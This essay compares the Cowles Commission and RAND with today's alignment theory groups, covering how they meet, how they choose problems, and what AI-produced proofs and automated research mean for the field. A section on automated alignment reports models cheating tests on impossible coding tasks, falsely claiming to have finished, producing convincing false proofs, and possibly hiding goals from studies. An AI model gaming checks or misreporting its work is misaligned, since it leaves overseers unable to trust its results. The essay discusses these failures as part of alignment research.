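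This is only one case, and most of the details come from the person who lost the job. It is good evidence that Resolution will give up a researcher it wanted because of his public statements about politics, but much weaker evidence about how it treats strange ideas in mathematics, which its research directors are free to pursue. If Ngo is right that the science of agents includes politics, political statements are hard to separate from research ideas, though this matters more for agent foundations than for complexity theory.

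Cowles kept Klein although he was a Communist, and RAND kept Bellman through the trouble over his security clearance. Both institutes gained from keeping them, but at Cowles, at least, politics added to the hostility of some Chicago economists. Irving is worried about people who would never apply, and nobody can count how many there are.

### Meetings then and now

Alignment theorists have one large annual conference, ILIAD, which began in 2024. The 2025 meeting lasted five days, and the organizers expected more than a hundred people, including Scott Garrabrant from agent foundations, Murfet from Timaeus and Jacob Hilton from ARC. They planned for 150 to 200 people in August 2026. Participants propose and lead the sessions.

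| | Length | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado conferences, 1935–40 | Most of July each year | More than 100 visitors by 1939 | Heard papers, with plenty of free time |
| Cowles staff meetings, 1946 | Twice a week | Seldom more than 10 | Discussed one or two drafts |
| Activity analysis conference, 1949 | 5 days | About 50 | Heard 34 papers |
| First two MIRI workshops, 2012–13 | 8 days and 3 weeks | 4 and 12 | Worked together on open problems |
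| ILIAD, 2026 | 5 days | 150–200 | Led their own sessions |

In 1946 a member of the core Cowles team could attend about a hundred staff meetings, mostly with the same seven colleagues. Someone who attends ILIAD every summer spends five days a year with a large group, and may talk at length with twenty or thirty people.

For the rest of the year, many alignment researchers in Berkeley share offices. ARC works in a building called Constellation with fifteen to twenty other organizations, most of them concerned with AI safety. Constellation serves three free meals a day, and ARC's visitor made a point of sitting at different tables. John Williams hoped RAND's building would encourage similar mixing. Resolution also wants its researchers to work in one building and talk regularly, although some of them work from London and Melbourne.

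Forum posts have largely replaced circulated drafts. A draft like Haavelmo's essay reached only the people he sent it to, but anyone can read a forum post the day it appears, and strangers can raise doubts, as they did about logical induction. However, a stranger can also stop reading at the first difficult equation, whereas the Cowles staff went through a colleague's draft together. Online arguments also drift, and Ngo came to regard one long exchange about his Twitter activity as mostly a waste of time.

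### Does the form of a meeting affect the results?

Economists have some good evidence that meeting in person leads to collaboration. In an experiment reported in 2017, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues assigned medical researchers at Harvard to different rooms for a 90-minute session. Two people who shared a room were 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together. In 2012 a hurricane forced American political scientists to cancel their annual meeting. Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leon and Ben McQuillin found that people who would have attended became 16 percent less likely to write an article with one another.

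Christian Catalini studied a university campus in Paris where the removal of asbestos forced laboratories to move. Those that ended up next to each other were 3.5 times as likely to do joint research, and laboratories that had been neighbours kept working together after they moved apart. This suggests that even a temporary stay at a place like Constellation can have lasting effects.

However, these studies measured who worked together, and people can work together for years without proving anything important. The studies also didn't compare month-long meetings with short ones.

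The history of the institutes offers a few hints about workshop length. The 1939 conference in Colorado mattered most for econometrics because Haavelmo, Wald and Marschak kept meeting after it. Koopmans's guests in 1949 had only a month's notice, so they must have brought work already well under way. Several papers from MIRI's December 2013 workshop also continued earlier work.

In these cases, a short meeting was enough for people to find each other or present their work, but a small group needed months or years to develop the theory. Arrow and Nash, however, didn't need a group to prove their best-known theorems. Cowles also started its twice-weekly meetings at about the time it hired its best people, so nobody can separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of the hiring.

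Ngo, who has given money to alignment events, has become more sceptical of conferences in general and suspects that some people go mainly to feel important. He worries less about conferences on agent foundations. Iliad could test this fairly cheaply by copying the Harvard experiment. It would randomly assign people to small working groups, then check a year or two later which of them had written papers together and whether anyone else had used the results.

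## Choosing problems in the two periods

Good colleagues and long meetings don't help much if a group is working on the wrong problem. Cowles and RAND started with aims about as vague as "make AI safe". RAND, for example, hoped for a science of warfare. At both, somebody had to find a question that a mathematician could answer, and somebody had to notice if it was the wrong question.

### The earlier pattern

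In much of the work, researchers started from a practical question, replaced it with a simplified model, proved a theorem about the model, and then learned from data or a client whether the answer was useful.

| | Practical question | Simplified model | Theorem | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | How should the Air Force schedule flights and supplies? | Weighted sums with limits | Duality | Planners and oil refiners used the answers |
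| Cowles econometrics | What would a new policy do to output? | Simultaneous equations | Conditions for identification | Forecasts for 1946–48 |
| Game theory at RAND | How should a commander act against an enemy who reacts? | Games with known payoffs | Minimax and Nash's equilibrium | Experiments, and an Air Force that lost interest |
| RAND's bombing study | How should the Air Force attack the Soviet Union? | Most damage per dollar in one strike | None | Officers read it and objected |

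The most damaging mistakes were in the simplified models. Paxson's team ignored the shortage of bombs, Klein left money out of his consumption equation, and zero-sum game models did not fit nuclear war. Mistakes in proofs did far less harm. Dantzig's proof linking games to linear programs and Arrow's first impossibility theorem both had gaps, but nobody seems to have made a bad plan because of them.

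Data and clients could also expose a mistake quickly. Marshall tested Klein's model in 1949, a year before Klein's book about it came out. By contrast, Arrow and Debreu proved that equilibrium prices exist in a certain kind of economy, and Scarf didn't show until six years later that prices in such an economy might never settle at equilibrium.

Arrow's impossibility theorem needed no experiment. An impossibility theorem can be useful as soon as people agree that they wanted what it rules out.

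### Agent foundations

MIRI's researchers had a somewhat practical question, which was how anyone could trust an AI that can rewrite its own program. They had simplified models, such as programs that act only on what they can prove, and theorems, the best known being logical induction. They couldn't test their work on a real case, because nobody had built such an AI and no client was waiting for one. MIRI could only check whether a result had the properties earlier writers wanted, and its main institutional funder asked experts for their opinions of the work. When MIRI closed the team in 2024, its leaders thought time was running out, but no experiment or theorem had shown that the team was working on the wrong problems.

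Some critics think they were. One argument is that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any theory of it will rest on absurd simplifications, and studying human intelligence closely would be more useful. The paper on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code credits its main result to an early contributor, who now calls the subject extremely fun but doubts that it has much connection with the AI systems people are building.

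Defenders reply that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet. Their main argument is that people might not get to learn from the first misaligned superintelligence the way engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge, so the theory has to come before the system it describes.

In a 2018 dialogue, Yudkowsky imagined people who want to fly to the Moon but have no theory of mechanics. A few of them are trying to work out how fast a cannonball would have to go to circle the Earth forever. On an Earth without air or mountains, the answer is √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres a second, where *g* is the acceleration of a falling object and *R* is the Earth's radius. The others are wrong to complain that nobody plans to travel by cannonball, because people who can't work out this speed are not ready to aim a rocket.

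But Newton could check his theory long before anyone built a rocket. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth 1/3,600 as fast as the apple does, and its orbit, which astronomers had already measured, shows that it does. Researchers in agent foundations don't have a comparable check, although AI agents that can read one another's code might now provide one for the theorem about cooperation.

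Critics prefer the example of the steam engine, which pumped water out of mines for a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics. Defenders answer that James Watt's improved engine depended on experiments by his friend Joseph Black, who had measured how much heat it takes to boil water. Watt later wrote that Black's theory had not suggested the improvement, but that Black's knowledge and way of reasoning had helped a great deal.

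The two sides also disagree about how much agent foundations could achieve if it succeeded. Richard Ngo compares it to expected utility theory, which changed how many people think about decisions. He concedes that most people don't expect anything nearly as powerful from agent foundations, but he relies on the judgment of its leading researchers, who he thinks can see most clearly how such a theory might come about. That may be so, but they also chose the subject because they had high hopes for it.

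A complete theory of the kind MIRI wanted would cover more kinds of agent than Savage's expected utility theory. But expected utility theory spread partly because people can apply it by hand, and Allais could test it in 1952 by asking colleagues to choose between lotteries. Nobody can run a logical inductor on a realistic problem. Agent foundations would probably need much simpler results than it has now to have a similar influence.

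Supporters add that agent foundations costs little and fails harmlessly, since a group that can't solve the mathematics won't build anything dangerous. This is mostly right, and MIRI's budgets were tiny next to the cost of training a large model. But a theory of good planning can also help people build better planners, as Bellman's did.

### Mechanistic estimation and debate

ARC's work on mechanistic estimation comes closer to the earlier pattern. It has a practical question about rare catastrophes, a simplified model (random networks), and theorems by Wu and colleagues. Anyone can test an estimate in hours rather than years by comparing it with the result of sampling, and ARC's estimates have already failed this test on deep networks. Christiano has also said how soon ARC is likely to find out if the approach is failing, which is close to what Friedman wanted from Cowles.

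The simplified model is again the most likely place for a serious mistake, because developers care about trained networks. Wu and colleagues expect their approach to suit cases where someone can specify the inputs and the measure of error exactly, such as board games, formal mathematics or simulated physical environments. Questions from the public don't fit this description.

Ngo thinks that machine-learning theorists have often chosen problems because they could prove things about them. For decades, many of them studied models with fewer adjustable values than data points, which explains little about modern neural networks. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman suggested asking why networks with many adjustable values don't simply fit the noise in their data, but few theorists took up the question until deep learning made it hard to ignore. ARC has a better reason to start with random networks,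 because it tried trained ones first and failed, but its theorems could still turn out not to apply to trained networks.

Debate went through all four steps. The practical question was how a person could judge an answer they could not have found themselves. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei modelled this as a game. They proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with only modest time can get the right answer to any question that a computer could settle with modest memory, however long the computer took.

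Beth Barnes tested debate in experiments with human debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that she found and fixed several ways for dishonest debaters to win before she got stuck on obfuscated arguments. The proof was correct, but it assumed that debaters could always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes learned that this assumption was wrong years before AI systems could debate well enough to show it. Debate also has possible clients, because all the leading AI companies use models to help supervise other models.

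### When proofs become cheap

Cowles and RAND had machines for arithmetic, but people had to find the proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. OpenAI wrote the results out fully in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026).

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). There is no version for people to read. Alpöge tried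 to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

Mathematicians had stated both problems precisely long before any AI worked on them. Alpöge also guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

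Alignment researchers have few problems stated this precisely. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, the easier part now takes little effort with AI.

Suppose an AI proves that some training method produces unsafe answers less than once in a billion uses. A proof-checker can confirm the proof without anyone reading it, but someone still has to read the theorem, decide whether "unsafe" covers what people fear, and find out whether the assumptions match how developers train their models. Mistakes in proofs did little harm at Cowles and RAND, and a proof-checker would not have caught Paxson's failure to count the bombs.

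Irving is more hopeful about definitions. He thinks the right ones may be fairly simple, and that few people have looked hard for them. For example, he would like a mathematical model of an AI that learns from human text, then repeatedly generates its own data and trains on it. The model should reproduce some odd effects already found in experiments. In one, an AI trained to like owls generates lists of numbers, and a second AI trained on those numbers comes to like owls too. A definition that can't account for such effects is wrong or incomplete, so researchers could test definitions before trying to prove anything about safety.

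### Theory as a filter

Resolution expects theory to help people decide which results of automated research to believe. It claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

Checking ideas with both theory and experiment makes sense if the two fail in different ways. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work. An experiment passes all 10, but also 5 percent of the rest, or about 50, so only one in six of the ideas that pass works. If a theoretical check has the same error rate but its errors are independent, it leaves the 10 good ideas and two or three bad ones, so about four in five work. But if the same bad ideas pass both checks, the second check is useless.

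Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write the most detailed case against relying on automated research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble even if the AI researchers are not secretly working against people. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well, such as spotting a bus in a picture, but are much worse at judging what an experiment on today's models implies about a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues say that people are also bad at supervising the choice of research directions.

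They give several reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch than a person's. Developers train research AIs to win the approval of human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes no person would think to look for. An AI might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being checked for hidden motives. AI systems can also produce far more papers than anyone has time to review. Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed 29 percent of the time that it had finished.

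Papers that are each correct can still mislead as a group if they all rely on the same theory. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50 percent chance of missing an AI's hidden goal. If the studies are independent, all ten miss it about once in a thousand tries. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and the studies are worthless if it is. Then all ten miss the goal about 10 percent of the time, a hundred times as often as when they are independent.

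These objections weaken Resolution's claim but don't refute it. A computer can check a complete proof, however alien the reasoning. But Bowkis and colleagues report that models already produce convincing but false proofs, and a computer can't check these if they are incomplete. Deciding whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system is also a fuzzy task. Theory is therefore a good way to catch mistakes in reasoning, but a less reliable way to catch mistakes in the choice of model.

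Most sciences make up for bad judgment by trying again. Irving says that the developers of the Go program AlphaGo once had a version that looked superhuman when it played copies of itself. A human then beat it easily, and they fixed the problem. A mistake about alignment might go unnoticed until the system was in use and doing serious harm. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 20 percent chance of a serious capabilities mistake and a 20 percent chance of a serious alignment mistake. Developers can repair a weak model and carry on. But the chance of getting through five generations without an alignment mistake is only 33 percent (0.8⁵), and a single such mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

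The research group Epoch AI has some evidence on how well models judge research. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the group gave models some of its regular work, including planning research projects, and the leading models averaged 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the best model averaged 82 percent, but none of the six tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

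That last habit is a problem for anyone who hopes to use models to filter other models' work. Epoch studies trends in AI, so its tasks may be a poor guide to how models perform in mathematics, and the scores are rising fast. But picking out the key finding is close to what Koopmans did when he saw what Dantzig's planning method meant for economics, and an institute that could produce proofs easily would need that skill most.

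Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers could give an AI the notes and code from partway through a project whose outcome is too recent for the AI to have seen, and check whether it continues the work as well as the original team did.

### What a deadline changes

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 50% success is doubling about every 3.6 months. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away, though he thinks it could take ten. It seems obvious that people who expect so little time should drop any problem that needs a decade.

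Whether an institute should choose short problems over long ones depends on how sure it is that superintelligence will arrive soon. Suppose it can choose between a one-year problem with a 10 percent chance of success and an eight-year problem with a 50 percent chance, and the two results would be equally useful. If there is a 70 percent chance that superintelligence arrives in three years and a 30 percent chance that it takes more than ten, the long problem has a 15 percent chance of being solved in time and the short one has a 10 percent chance. The short problem is the better choice only if the early date is more than 80 percent likely. Governments might also slow AI down, and defenders of agent foundations point out that methods good enough for human-level AI may fail on something much more intelligent, so long problems could matter even after the early date has passed.

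If AI can do seven of the eight years' work in a few months, the long problem becomes a short one, provided that somebody has stated it exactly enough to hand over. This makes definitions worth working on early, even for theories that people could not finish without AI.

A deadline also favours problems where researchers can quickly find out they are wrong. Barnes could change the rules of debate and run another round, whereas Arrow and Debreu had to wait for Scarf. Irving wants problems that need only shallow mathematics for a similar reason. A new way to model fast, intuitive reasoning might take six months or a year, but a deep theory that takes decades would come too late if his dates are right.

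Irving doesn't think Resolution should put everything into its most promising problem, even near the end. Extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains on any one problem, and researchers who expect to lose their jobs whenever another team does well will find it hard to think. He also expects that a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model, people will be arguing about how much time is left.
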